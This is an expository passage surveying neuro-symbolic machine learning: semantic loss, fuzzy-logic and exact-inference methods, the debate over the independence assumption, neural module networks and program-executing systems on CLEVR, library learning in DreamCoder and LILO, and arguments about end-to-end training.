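In digit addition, the rule connects the symbols to a label. A rule can also help when there is no label, if it holds for every possible input. Semantic loss applies weighted model counting to such rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. Suppose a network assigns "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" a probability of 0.5 for a given photograph. If the two are independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

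A developer with a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones can add this penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty discourages impossible combinations on the unlabelled photographs, but it does not indicate which lamp is on.

Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead of counting assignments. In the description given by *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, each object becomes a list of numbers, and each predicate becomes a small neural network that outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Words such as "and" become arithmetic operations on truth values, so that training can adjust the networks to make the rules as true as possible. One version of "and" is the Łukasiewicz conjunction,

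T(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1).

If "A is 1" is true to degree 0.8 and "B is 2" is true to degree 0.7, their conjunction is true to degree 0.5. Multiplication, another common choice, would give 0.56.

Fuzzy truth values require computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, but they ignore connections between its parts. Maene and colleagues note that the multiplication version gives the right probability only if the formula's clauses are independent. In their example, (a ∨ b) has a probability of 0.55 and (¬b ∨ c) has a probability of 0.925. Multiplying them gives 0.509, but the correct value is 0.475 because b appears in both clauses. The Łukasiewicz version can also produce a gradient of zero. In the other reading of the digits, "A is 2" and "B is 1" have truth values of 0.1 and 0.3, so their conjunction is 0. It stays at 0 after any small change to either value, so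 gradient descent has no basis for adjusting them.

The methods also differ in what happens after training. DeepProbLog runs its program on every new input, so changing the program was enough to extend it to three-digit numbers. Semantic loss applies only during training, so nothing prevents the trained network from classifying a light as both red and green. Logic Tensor Networks have the same limitation when their rules are only an extra term in the loss, although the iterative version in *Grounding vs. Compositionality* still applies its rules when solving new puzzles. Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty lets a network trade the rule off against other goals and doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on future inputs. Such a guarantee requires checking or restricting the outputs themselves, as some robots do with shields that block unsafe actions.

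This difference affects compositional generalisation. Rules that remain in place after training apply to new combinations just as they do to old ones, as long as the network identifies the symbols correctly. If the rules were used only as a training penalty, the network must generalise them as well as the symbols, so it faces the same problem as any other end-to-end network.

### Engines without gradients

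A system that learns by gradient descent can include a symbolic engine that provides no gradient, such as a Sudoku checker or a route planner. Marra and colleagues call the opposite view a misconception. Training requires knowing how the loss changes when the network's outputs change, and there are several ways to find this out without differentiating the engine.

One approach is to search through the possible assignments of values to symbols. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) fills in the symbols one at a time and checks each partial assignment with a procedure called an oracle. The oracle returns 1 if every way of completing the assignment gives the right answer, and 0 if none does. Otherwise it returns a star, meaning undecided, and the search picks another symbol and tries each of its values.

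This can save a lot of work. Suppose two four-digit numbers must have a sum ending in 3, and the search has set both of their last digits to 1. The oracle can immediately return 0, which eliminates a million ways of reading the other six digits. The final result is still a sum of products of the network's probabilities, so it has an ordinary gradient whatever program the oracle runs. Valentin and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the oracle is never wrong and always decides complete assignments. An oracle that often returns a star makes the search slower but no less accurate. The simplest oracle runs the symbolic program and returns a star whenever the program needs a symbol that has no value yet.

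Another approach uses the engine to produce labels. EM-NeSy, the method of Seibt and colleagues, computes the posterior for each symbol, as in the right-hand column of the table above, and trains the network on it as if it were a label. It works with any engine that can compute or estimate the posterior.

Abductive learning also produces labels, but it settles on one explanation. If the network reads both images as 1 and the label is 3, the system looks for a revision that fits the label, such as changing B to 2. It then trains the network on the revised digits. The network's probabilities help decide which digit to revise, but the reasoning itself doesn't involve weighing the alternatives.

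Training on only one explanation can reduce accuracy. Seibt and colleagues tested a version of their method that trains only on the most probable set of digits. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy averaged 33 per cent and varied enormously from run to run, whereas training on the full posterior gave 93 per cent. They think it likely that committing to the single best explanation biases learning and leads to poor solutions.

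Route planning needs a different technique. In one common benchmark, the input is a map from the computer game Warcraft. The network estimates a difficulty score for crossing each square, and a solver finds the route with the lowest total score. A slight change in one score usually leaves the route unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE) repeatedly calls the solver with altered scores and uses the differences between the resulting routes as a substitute gradient, which indicates which squares' scores should rise or fall. A related technique, black-box differentiation, also builds a substitute gradient from extra calls to the solver.

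In Seibt and colleagues' experiments, I-MLE reached 95 per cent accuracy on maps of 12 by 12 squares and 93 per cent on maps of 30 by 30. Their own method, with posteriors estimated from samples, reached 99 per cent on the smaller maps but averaged only 70 per cent on the larger ones because some runs failed. Training on the larger maps took about eight minutes with their method and nearly four hours with I-MLE, which gave the most dependable results on those maps but relied on slow calls to a solver.

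### The cost of exact inference

All the exact methods have to add up the weights of a set of assignments that may be extremely large. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible readings, and two eight-digit numbers have 10 quadrillion. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. Maene and colleagues report that even approximating the count or its gradient with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, so approximation does not avoid the difficulty in general.

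Compiling the formula into a circuit helps when the circuit is small, because a computer can evaluate it in time proportional to its size and reuse it for every example. But in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the formula. KLay speeds up each evaluation by rearranging the circuit so that a graphics processor can evaluate many parts at once. As Marra and colleagues point out, this kind of acceleration doesn't remove the computation needed to build the circuit.

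These are worst cases, and addition is much easier. When you add two long numbers column by column, each column affects the next only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. A program can therefore go through the columns in turn, keeping one probability for "carry 0" and one for "carry 1", without listing the full set of readings. Belief propagation, a general method for passing probabilities between connected variables, uses this structure to compute exact answers.

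Seibt and colleagues used belief propagation to train on numbers with 100 digits each in under nine minutes. Differentiating through the same calculation in the usual way took 36 minutes and more than twice the memory. DeepStochLog, an exact system that relies on compilation, timed out at 15 digits. But belief propagation loses its guarantee when the constraints form loops, as they do in Sudoku, and it failed completely on 9 by 9 grids.

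With belief propagation, EM-NeSy got 93 per cent of sums right with four digits per number, 75 per cent with 15, and only 9 per cent with 100. Most of this decline comes from misread images and would occur even with perfect reasoning. A sum of two 100-digit numbers contains 200 images, and a single misreading almost always makes the answer wrong. A network that reads 99 per cent of digits correctly would get all 200 right only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the 30 images in a sum of two 15-digit numbers.

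#### Sampling

For problems without such a structure, the alternative that needs the least computation is sampling. The system draws random readings from the network's probabilities and checks which ones fit the label. This works well when there are few possibilities. Valentin and colleagues tested a task in which three features of a leaf, with 120 combinations, determine the plant's species. A simple sampling method reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for their exact method.

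Sampling fails on larger problems at the start of training, when the network's outputs are close to random. A random reading of two four-digit numbers has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the right sum, and a sample with the wrong sum provides almost no information. In an experiment by Maene and colleagues with numbers of this size, the sampled gradient was useless for about the first 700 training steps. The network got past this stage only because they trained it with exact gradients. Sampling became accurate once the network's outputs were confident.

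*EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN*, or EXAL (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024), describes a better sampler, which draws only from readings that explain the label and weights them by the network's probabilities. In Seibt and colleagues' comparison, it reached 91 per cent with four digits and 63 per cent with 15. With 100 digits, it reached 7 per cent after more than six hours.

Digit addition may also make approximations look better than they are. Maene and colleagues tried a range of fast methods, including fuzzy logic, on 33 formulas from a model-counting competition, each with fewer than 1,000 variables. The task was only to find probabilities that make the formula likely to be true. None of the methods managed this consistently, although exact solvers could easily handle all the formulas.

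#### Learned approximation and guaranteed bounds

A-NeSI trains additional neural networks to predict the result of the inference, using examples it generates by running the symbolic program. Once trained, these networks make predictions very fast, but the predictions are not guaranteed to be correct.

DPNL's approximate version does come with a guarantee, because it reports upper and lower bounds on the answer when it stops the search early. In the digit example, the bounds on the probability that the sum is 3 start at 0 and 1. If B can only be 1 or 2, the sum can't be 3 when A is 0, and ruling out that case lowers the upper bound to 0.9. Ruling out "A is 1 and B is 1" lowers it by another 0.24, to 0.66. Confirming "A is 1 and B is 2" raises the lower bound to 0.56. If the search stops there, the midpoint of 0.61 is certain to be within 0.05 of the true value, which is 0.59.

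Valentin and colleagues compared these methods on addition. The percentages are the share of test sums each system got right, and the times are seconds of reasoning per training example.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91% (0.48 s) | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91% (0.03 s) | 87% (0.48 s) | 83% (6.1 s) | timed out |
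| DPNL, stopped early | 91% (0.006 s) | 86% (0.03 s) | 83% (0.27 s) | 72% (1.9 s) |
| A-NeSI | 90% (0.02 s) | 77% (0.02 s) | 66% (0.03 s) | 70% (0.03 s) |

Stopping early barely reduced accuracy with up to four digits and made eight digits feasible, though at eight the results varied widely between runs. A-NeSI's time hardly changed as the numbers got longer. Its low accuracy with four digits is mostly due to a short training schedule. Its creators report 93 per cent after 100 passes through the data, and Seibt and colleagues also measured 93 per cent. All the systems trained for longer on eight digits, which is why A-NeSI appears to improve there. With 15 digits, its accuracy fell to 56 per cent in Seibt and colleagues' tests, and with 100 it produced a numerical overflow.

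Stopping too early prevents learning. With 0.05 seconds per example, DPNL did about as well as guessing at judging whether 4 by 4 Sudoku grids were valid. With 0.08 seconds it reached 88 per cent accuracy, and more time barely helped. On 9 by 9 grids, which have 10⁸¹ possible readings, it reached 76 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for A-NeSI. Both systems started from a network that could already read digits.

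Some methods avoid the global sum. Pseudo-likelihood, for example, trains a model to predict each variable from the values of all the others, so it never has to consider every combination. Marra and colleagues report that this has made it possible to train protein-design models on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. Neuro-symbolic learning can therefore be practical despite the worst-case results, but those results mean that a designer usually has to find an inference method that suits the structure of the problem, and that a system that works on one problem may be far too slow for another of the same size.

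### The dispute over independence

Most of these systems assume that the concepts are independent once the input is known, which is why the digit example could multiply 0.8 by 0.7. Without this assumption, the network would need a separate probability for every combination of concepts. For 20 true-or-false concepts, that means about a million probabilities instead of 20.

Van Krieken and colleagues argued in 2024 that the independence assumption does serious harm. In the traffic-light example, suppose that a photograph doesn't show which lamp is on, so the network should assign equal probabilities to "only red" and "only green". An independent model would have to give each lamp a 0.5 probability of being on, which gives the forbidden case of both being on a probability of 0.25. It can satisfy the rule completely only by making one of the lamps certain to be off, even though the photograph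 contains no evidence for that. Van Krieken and colleagues proved more generally that an independent model can minimise the semantic loss only by fixing the values of enough concepts to guarantee that the rule holds.

They also showed that the assumption makes training harder. When the sum is 3, the perfect solutions are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). A model halfway between (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives each image an even chance of being a 1 or a 2, so the probability of the right sum falls to 0.5. Moving from one solution to another therefore means passing through worse predictions. A model without the assumption could divide its probability between the two pairs and still give the right sum a probability of 1.

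Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias came from a missing part of the loss. The earlier analysis had used only examples that obey the rule, but semantic loss as originally defined also covers examples that break it. They built a version of the traffic-light task from MNIST images, with a 1 for a lamp that is on and a 0 for a lamp that is off, and included pairs that broke the rule. Networks with the independence assumption learned to recognise both lamps correctly. Trained without the rule-breaking pairs, they predicted "both off" for every input. A network with one output for each of the four combinations, and so no independence assumption, did badly even with the full data, giving the same output for all three permitted combinations.

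They also argued that a program built from independent choices can still express dependence. For example, a DeepProbLog program can include a hidden coin toss that turns on the red lamp if it lands heads and the green lamp if it lands tails. The lamps then depend on each other, even though the toss is an independent event.

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answered that the reply had used a task in which the data identify the right concepts, and they tested one in which the data don't. Each example is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label records only whether the digits differ. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves all the labels correct, so a network can't learn from the data which images are 0s and which are 1s. Independent networks learned to predict the label in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them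 they confidently read 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s.

When the digits differ, a model that reflected this ambiguity would give the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. A model that treats the digits as independent can't do that. Giving each digit even odds spreads the probability evenly over all four combinations, so the model can no longer predict the label. Removing the independence assumption isn't enough, because a network with one output per combination learned the even split only with a special loss that rewards spreading probability over every valid reading. Van Krieken and colleagues accept the point about hidden coin tosses, but note that the programs in common benchmarks don't include them.

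The two sides are mostly right about different situations. If the training data determine the concepts and the input shows them clearly, an independent model can represent the right answer and often learns it. But if the data are ambiguous or part of the scene is hidden, an independent model can be confidently wrong about its concepts with no sign of this in its answers. Marra and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice that restricts particular systems, not the whole field. It is still the usual choice because it makes inference require much less computation.

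## Assembling modules and programs for each problem

The systems that add digits apply one rule to every pair of images, but questions about pictures are more varied. "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" and "Is the cylinder the same colour as the cube?" both involve finding cubes but require different calculations. Some neuro-symbolic systems therefore assemble reusable parts to suit each question. If the parts work in any arrangement, a system should handle a new combination of familiar steps as easily as one it has seen before.

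### Neural module networks

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues used small neural networks, called modules, as the parts. A parser analyses the question's grammar and produces a layout that specifies which modules to run and how to connect them. Most modules pass on heat maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever the picture shows something relevant.

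In a later version by Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, the modules have names such as "find", "relocate", "filter" and "count". The question about the cubes then has the layout

count(filter[cubes](relocate[left of](find[red sphere]))),

which the computer evaluates from the inside out. Suppose that the picture shows five objects in a row, and the modules give them these values:

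| Step | Blue cube | Green cylinder | Grey cube | Red sphere | Yellow cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find[red sphere] | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| relocate[left of] | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| find[cubes] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| filter[cubes] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

"Filter" runs "find" again, this time for cubes, and keeps the smaller of the two values for each object. Only the blue and grey cubes score highly both as cubes and as things to the left of the sphere. "Count" turns the last row into a score for each possible answer, and "2" should score highest. (The real maps cover a grid of 150 cells, not a tidy list of objects.)

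Given the layout, the modules can learn all this from questions and answers, without anyone labelling the spheres and cubes. If the network answers "3", the gradient of the loss passes back through every module and is used to adjust its weights. The same "find" module is used for thousands of other questions, so a change that helps only with this one will tend to raise the loss elsewhere. The module names are only for people's convenience. "Find" starts with random weights, and training determines whether it learns to find things.

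Andreas and colleagues tested their system on 244 yes-or-no questions about simple pictures of coloured shapes. A conventional network got 65 per cent right, barely more than the 63 per cent it could have got by always giving the most common answer. The module network got 91 per cent. When they trained it without any questions that needed six modules, it still got 90 per cent of those questions right. This is a case of productivity, although the structure of the longer questions came from outside the trained modules.

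On ordinary photographs, the modules alone scored 43 per cent, less than the 49 per cent of a network given only the question. Adding a second network that read the whole question raised the score to 55 per cent, slightly better than earlier systems. The second network supplied details that the parser had dropped, such as the difference between "what is flying" and "what are flying". It also supplied good guesses, for example that a bear is probably brown.

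### Learning the layout

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed CLEVR, the usual test for these systems, because models could exploit biases in earlier tests to answer questions without reasoning. CLEVR consists of computer-generated pictures of up to ten simple objects, with questions that can take as many as 20 steps to answer. Each question comes with the program that computes its answer.

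The original parser didn't work on CLEVR. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a network that writes the layout one module at a time. Choosing a module is a discrete decision with no gradient, so they trained the network with reinforcement learning, which makes a layout more likely if it led to a good answer.

Trained only on answers, this system scored 69.0 per cent, about the same as an ordinary network with an attention mechanism (68.5 per cent). On questions that compare a property of two objects, it did no better than chance. Hu and colleagues then trained it to imitate layouts derived from CLEVR's own programs, which raised its score to 78.9 per cent, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 83.7 per cent. Learning the modules and their layout together was evidently much harder than learning the modules alone.

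### Programs that run over a list of objects

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the neural modules with ordinary code. In their system, NS-VQA, one network converts the picture into a table that lists each object's shape, colour, size, material and position. Another network converts the question into a program, such as

scene → filter red → filter sphere → unique → relate left → filter cube → count.

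A symbolic engine written in Python then runs the program on the table. In the five-object picture, the first two filters leave only the red sphere, and "unique" picks it out as a single object. "Relate left" returns the blue cube, the green cylinder and the grey cube. The last filter removes the cylinder, and "count" returns 2. If the table and the program are correct, the answer is correct too, no matter how long the program is.

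NS-VQA needs several kinds of label. Yi and colleagues trained the picture network on 4,000 images with every object outlined and described. They trained the question network on a few questions with their correct programs, then improved it through reinforcement learning on questions and answers. NS-VQA scored 74.4 per cent with 90 programs, one for each of CLEVR's question templates, 89.5 per cent with 180, and 99.8 per cent with 270.

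Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed the need for labelled programs and attributes. Their system, NS-CL, represents a concept such as "cube" as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. It compares this with a similar list describing the shape of each object:

p(object is a cube) = σ((s − γ) / τ).

Here, s measures how similar the lists are, γ and τ are constants, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, a similarity of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.88, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27. Each step of the program passes on these probabilities instead of a definite set of objects, so a wrong answer produces a gradient for every concept involved.

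NS-CL also has to learn to write programs by trial and error, which had gone badly for Hu and colleagues. It succeeds with a curriculum that begins with pictures of at most three objects and questions such as "What's the color of the cylinder?", then moves on to relations and longer questions. Mao and colleagues found this order essential. NS-CL learns what "red" looks like, but its designers supplied the domain-specific language, the code that executes operations such as "filter" and "count", and an object detector trained on 4,000 pictures with a box drawn around each object.

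### CLEVR then and now

NS-CL's most striking advantage was that it needed less data. Trained on a tenth of the images, it scored 98.9 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for MAC, an end-to-end attention network. TbD, a module network that learned from annotated programs, scored only 54.2 per cent, so modules alone did not make a system data-efficient. Mao and colleagues attribute NS-CL's efficiency to its separation of learned concepts from pre-programmed reasoning steps.

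They also trained systems on pictures with fewer than six objects and on short programs, then tested them on pictures and programs of any size. NS-CL scored 98.8 per cent and TbD 91.9 per cent. However, the networks that translate questions into programs had already trained on the full range of questions, so only the execution of longer programs was new.

Trained on all the data, MAC matched NS-CL's 98.9 per cent without any annotated programs. *MDETR* (2021) describes an end-to-end transformer that reached 99.7 per cent, but it first learned to locate the objects mentioned in each question, using labels derived from CLEVR's programs. Without this preliminary stage, it scored 68.2 per cent.

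By 2026, a small general-purpose model could pass the test without special training. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, gave 500 CLEVR questions to a model with 3 billion parameters, and it got 97.4 per cent right. (The scoring accepted any reply that contained the right answer, and the model may have seen similar pictures in training.)

| System | Training signal beyond answers | CLEVR accuracy |
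|---|---|---|
| Module network of Hu and colleagues | Layouts derived from annotated programs | 83.7% |
| NS-VQA | 270 programs; 4,000 images with labelled objects | 99.8% |
| NS-CL | Object boxes on 4,000 images | 98.9% |
| MAC (end-to-end) | None | 98.9% |
| MDETR (end-to-end) | Object boxes linked to words in the question | 99.7% |

These results are still good evidence that a symbolic engine can greatly reduce the training data needed, but they are no longer evidence that end-to-end networks can't answer such questions.

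### Searching for a program

In program synthesis, a system has to find a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and should then turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". The program consists of operations from a domain-specific language, here one for editing text.

Many programs fit a few examples. One that simply stores "Alan Turing → A.T." fits perfectly but is useless for Grace Hopper. The usual remedy is to prefer short programs. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write the goal as finding the program π that maximises

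log p(t | π) + log p(π | L),

where t is the task and L is the library of available operations. The first term rules out programs that don't reproduce the examples, and the second penalises long programs. If a library has ten equally likely operations, a program with three of them has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each further operation makes it ten times less likely.

The number of candidate programs is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten choices and 32 steps, it is 10³². A neural network can narrow the choices by predicting from the examples which operations the program will need. Adding useful operations to the language can reduce the number of steps. If larger operations shortened the program to five steps, there would be only 3.2 million candidates, even with 20 choices at each step. A network that narrowed those 20 choices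 to four would leave 1,024 candidates.

### Adding new words to the language

DreamCoder combines both ideas in a repeated cycle. It first uses a neural network to guide a search for programs that solve a set of training tasks. It then turns patterns shared by the solutions into new operations. Finally, it trains the network on the solved tasks and on new tasks generated by random programs that can use the new operations.

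For example, suppose it has found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number:

- double(list): if the list is empty, stop; otherwise output 2 × the first item, then apply double to the rest.
- lower(list): if the list is empty, stop; otherwise output the first item − 1, then apply lower to the rest.

Everything except the arithmetic is the same. DreamCoder can extract the shared part as a new operation, which programmers call "map":

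- map(f, list): if the list is empty, stop; otherwise output f(the first item), then apply map(f) to the rest.

The two programs shrink to map(× 2) and map(− 1), and a program that squares every number now takes one step. Here f is a variable in Marcus's sense, since it can be any operation. DreamCoder keeps a new operation if it shortens the solutions, taken together, by more than the length of its own definition. Finding the shared part is hard because the original programs rarely match this neatly. Ellis and colleagues give an example with about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, and they devised a compact way to represent all of them at once.

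New operations can build on earlier ones. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest item, then its nth largest, and finally to sort it by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program used five calls to the library. The same program would need 32 calls if written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find that longer version.

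On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. With the competition's longer time limit, it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best competitor. That competitor used a different hand-made library for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

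LILO adds a language model that proposes programs from English descriptions, names the new operations and writes short explanations of them. In one text-editing task, the compression step extracted the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" and labelled it fn_42. The language model renamed it vowel_regex, and later programs could define a consonant as "not vowel_regex". The names affect the system's performance as well as its readability. When Grand and colleagues gave the language model operations with labels like fn_42, it solved fewer tasks than it did without those operations. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in all three domains they tested.

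### Language models that write visual programs

VisProg (2022), from the Allen Institute for AI, and ViperGPT (2023), from Columbia University, apply program-writing to pictures. A language model writes a short program for each question, and the program calls vision models that other researchers have already trained. A program in the style of ViperGPT for the question about the cubes might be:

```
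sphere = image.find("red sphere")[0]
cubes = image.find("cube")
left = [c for c in cubes
        if c.horizontal_center < sphere.horizontal_center]
return len(left)
```

These systems need no training on the task. VisProg gives the language model a few example instructions with their programs, and ViperGPT gives it a description of the available functions. "Find" accepts almost any phrase, so the same program could count dogs to the left of a bicycle, whereas NS-CL would first have to learn those concepts.

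Amjith credits visual programming with strong accuracy on compositional questions but argues that it is less effective on new kinds of question because it depends on a library of human-built tools.

Some systems from 2025 and 2026 still divide the work between modules but don't use a program. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), a small vision model describes the picture in words, and a separate language model reasons from the description. One such vision model averaged 34.6 per cent when it solved visual mathematics and reasoning problems alone, and 39.0 per cent when paired with the reasoner. The reasoner was much stronger than the vision model, so this gain doesn't show that splitting the task helps in itself. The pair isn't neuro-symbolic by the definition of Mättas and colleagues, since no engine can execute or check a description in ordinary English.

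Amjith's system decomposes problems within a single network. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only if it asks and answers at least one sub-question and then gives the right final answer. On 500 questions about photographs, this training raised accuracy from 46.8 to 52.2 per cent. The same training without sub-questions raised it to 51.6 per cent, which is three fewer correct answers. On CLEVR, requiring sub-questions made the model trained on photographs less accurate, with a score of 81.0 per cent compared with 97.6 per cent when it answered directly.

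### Who chooses the primitives?

The most important objection to all these systems is that people choose the basic operations, or primitives, and that choice may solve most of the problem. NS-VQA's engine, for example, has a function for each logical operation used to generate CLEVR's questions, so the system only has to translate each question back into the program that produced it.

CLEVR-Humans tests systems on questions about CLEVR's pictures that were written by people rather than generated from templates. NS-VQA answered at most 67.8 per cent of them correctly, while MAC scored 81.5 per cent and MDETR 81.7 per cent after similar fine-tuning. Human questions can require steps for which NS-VQA has no function, whereas an end-to-end network isn't limited to a fixed list of functions. MDETR also had a pretrained language model, but MAC's result suggests that the fixed list handicapped NS-VQA.

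Using fewer labels doesn't necessarily mean that designers contribute less. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) describes a version of NS-VQA that learns without annotated programs. Its designers instead supply a dictionary that links "how many" to the counting function and "red" to the filter for red, plus a grammar that rules out invalid programs.

Choosing primitives by hand is also difficult. Grand and colleagues point out that leaving out a key operation can make a task unsolvable, while including too many can make the search impossibly slow. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) argue for modular neuro-symbolic designs but concede that existing systems are largely limited to particular domains and take a lot of expertise to deploy at scale.

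Library learning is the most direct reply. Ellis and colleagues started DreamCoder with arithmetic and a few general list operations, and gave it numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned 93 per cent of them, inventing operations for vectors and inverse-square laws. In another experiment, they removed even "map", leaving little more than recursion and a few operations from a 1959 programming language. After about five days on 64 processors, DreamCoder had solved all 20 introductory programming exercises and reinvented "map" and other standard operations.

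So a system can discover good primitives starting from very general ones. But people chose the tasks, and a set of exercises that all process lists is a strong hint that list operations will be useful. The experiments also started from numbers and symbols or from simple drawings, so they don't show that a system could discover primitives for interpreting photographs.

Advocates can also reply that pretrained models now supply the primitives, so nobody has to write a bicycle detector or decide in advance that bicycles matter. This makes the objection much weaker for recognising things, but someone still decides that the program can call "find" and what "find" should return. Relying on pretrained models also gives sceptics a new argument, since the most capable parts of ViperGPT are large networks trained end to end.

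### How errors spread

In the question about the cubes, suppose "find" picks the green cylinder instead of the red sphere. "Relocate" then correctly returns everything to the left of the cylinder, "filter" correctly keeps the blue cube, and "count" gives the wrong answer, 1. If "find" had picked the yellow cube, there would still be two cubes to its left, and the answer would be right by luck.

The parse can go wrong too. The parser used by Andreas and colleagues reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which leaves out work. Even perfect vision modules can't correct that error. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and found that 80 to 90 per cent of those for questions about simple properties were correct, but that parses of more complicated questions were wrong more often. New combinations are often complicated, so a system like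 this can fail at parsing in just the cases where its modules should help most.

An error in perception caused NS-VQA's worst result. One version of CLEVR restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders in training and swaps them in the test. A system may train on grey cubes and red cylinders, for example, and then be tested on red cubes and grey cylinders. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 per cent because its picture network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. The engine applied the right steps to a table containing many wrong shapes. MDETR, an end-to-end system, made the same mistake, but its accuracy fell only to 76.7 per cent, so it did better than the symbolic system on this test of compositional generalisation.

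NS-VQA was much easier to repair. Yi and colleagues retrained only the part that recognises shapes, using grey-scale pictures so that it couldn't rely on colour. Accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4 per cent without any training examples of them. NS-CL scored 98.9 per cent on the same test, but only when the networks that extract colour and shape were already trained and frozen. When it learned its visual concepts directly from the restricted pictures, it too confused shape with colour.

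Designers can limit the spread of errors by passing probabilities from one step to the next, as NS-CL does. If the system assigns a 60 per cent probability to one object being the sphere, later steps can still take the alternatives into account. Designers can also train one module to produce output that is more useful to the next. In *Clarification as Supervision*, training the vision model to write descriptions that helped the reasoner raised the average score from 39.0 to 43.4 per cent, so some of the earlier errors must have come from omissions or poor wording in the descriptions.

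Schuler and colleagues propose formal checks at each boundary, where a module's output would have to match a declared type and satisfy explicit constraints. These checks would catch a malformed table or a missing colour, but a type check would accept "cylinder" for a cube because both are valid shapes. Schuler and colleagues suggest that boundaries could also specify statistical properties, such as how often a module's confident predictions must be right. Checking these properties requires examples with known answers, and a module that passes on familiar pictures can still fail on new combinations.

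## The argument that end-to-end training is enough

Opponents of built-in structure would rather let a network learn the structure it needs from data, because designers can choose the wrong modules and operations. They argue that when end-to-end networks fail on new combinations, the training is usually at fault, as it may be in the "jump" test. If a network can do well on the training tasks only by recombining parts, gradient descent should produce a network that recombines them.

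Supporters also argue from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods overtake these systems as computing power grows. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. CLEVR fits the pattern, since end-to-end networks now match the systems with hand-written operations. But the general methods Sutton recommends are learning and search, and most chess and Go programs search by applying the exact rules of the game, which a programmer wrote down. The history is therefore much stronger evidence against hand-coding advice on how to play well than against using symbolic engines.

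### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to design training that rewards composition. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on 100,000 short episodes. Each episode has its own invented language, with a hidden grammar that assigns a colour to each of four words and an operation to each of three others. The network sees 14 example phrases with their meanings, which are written as rows of coloured circles, and has to work out the meanings of new phrases. Because the words change meaning between episodes, memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help. The network has to learn how to infer meanings from examples and combine them.

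One of these languages, which Lake and Baroni also taught to people, works like this:

- "Dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Anyone who has worked this out can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green. The network is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It receives the examples and the new phrase as one input, and its weights don't change during the test. Lake and Baroni kept this grammar out of training, including versions of it with different words and colours.

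The 25 people in the experiment answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers at random from its probabilities. On phrases with longer meanings than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. The network from the most systematic training run got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

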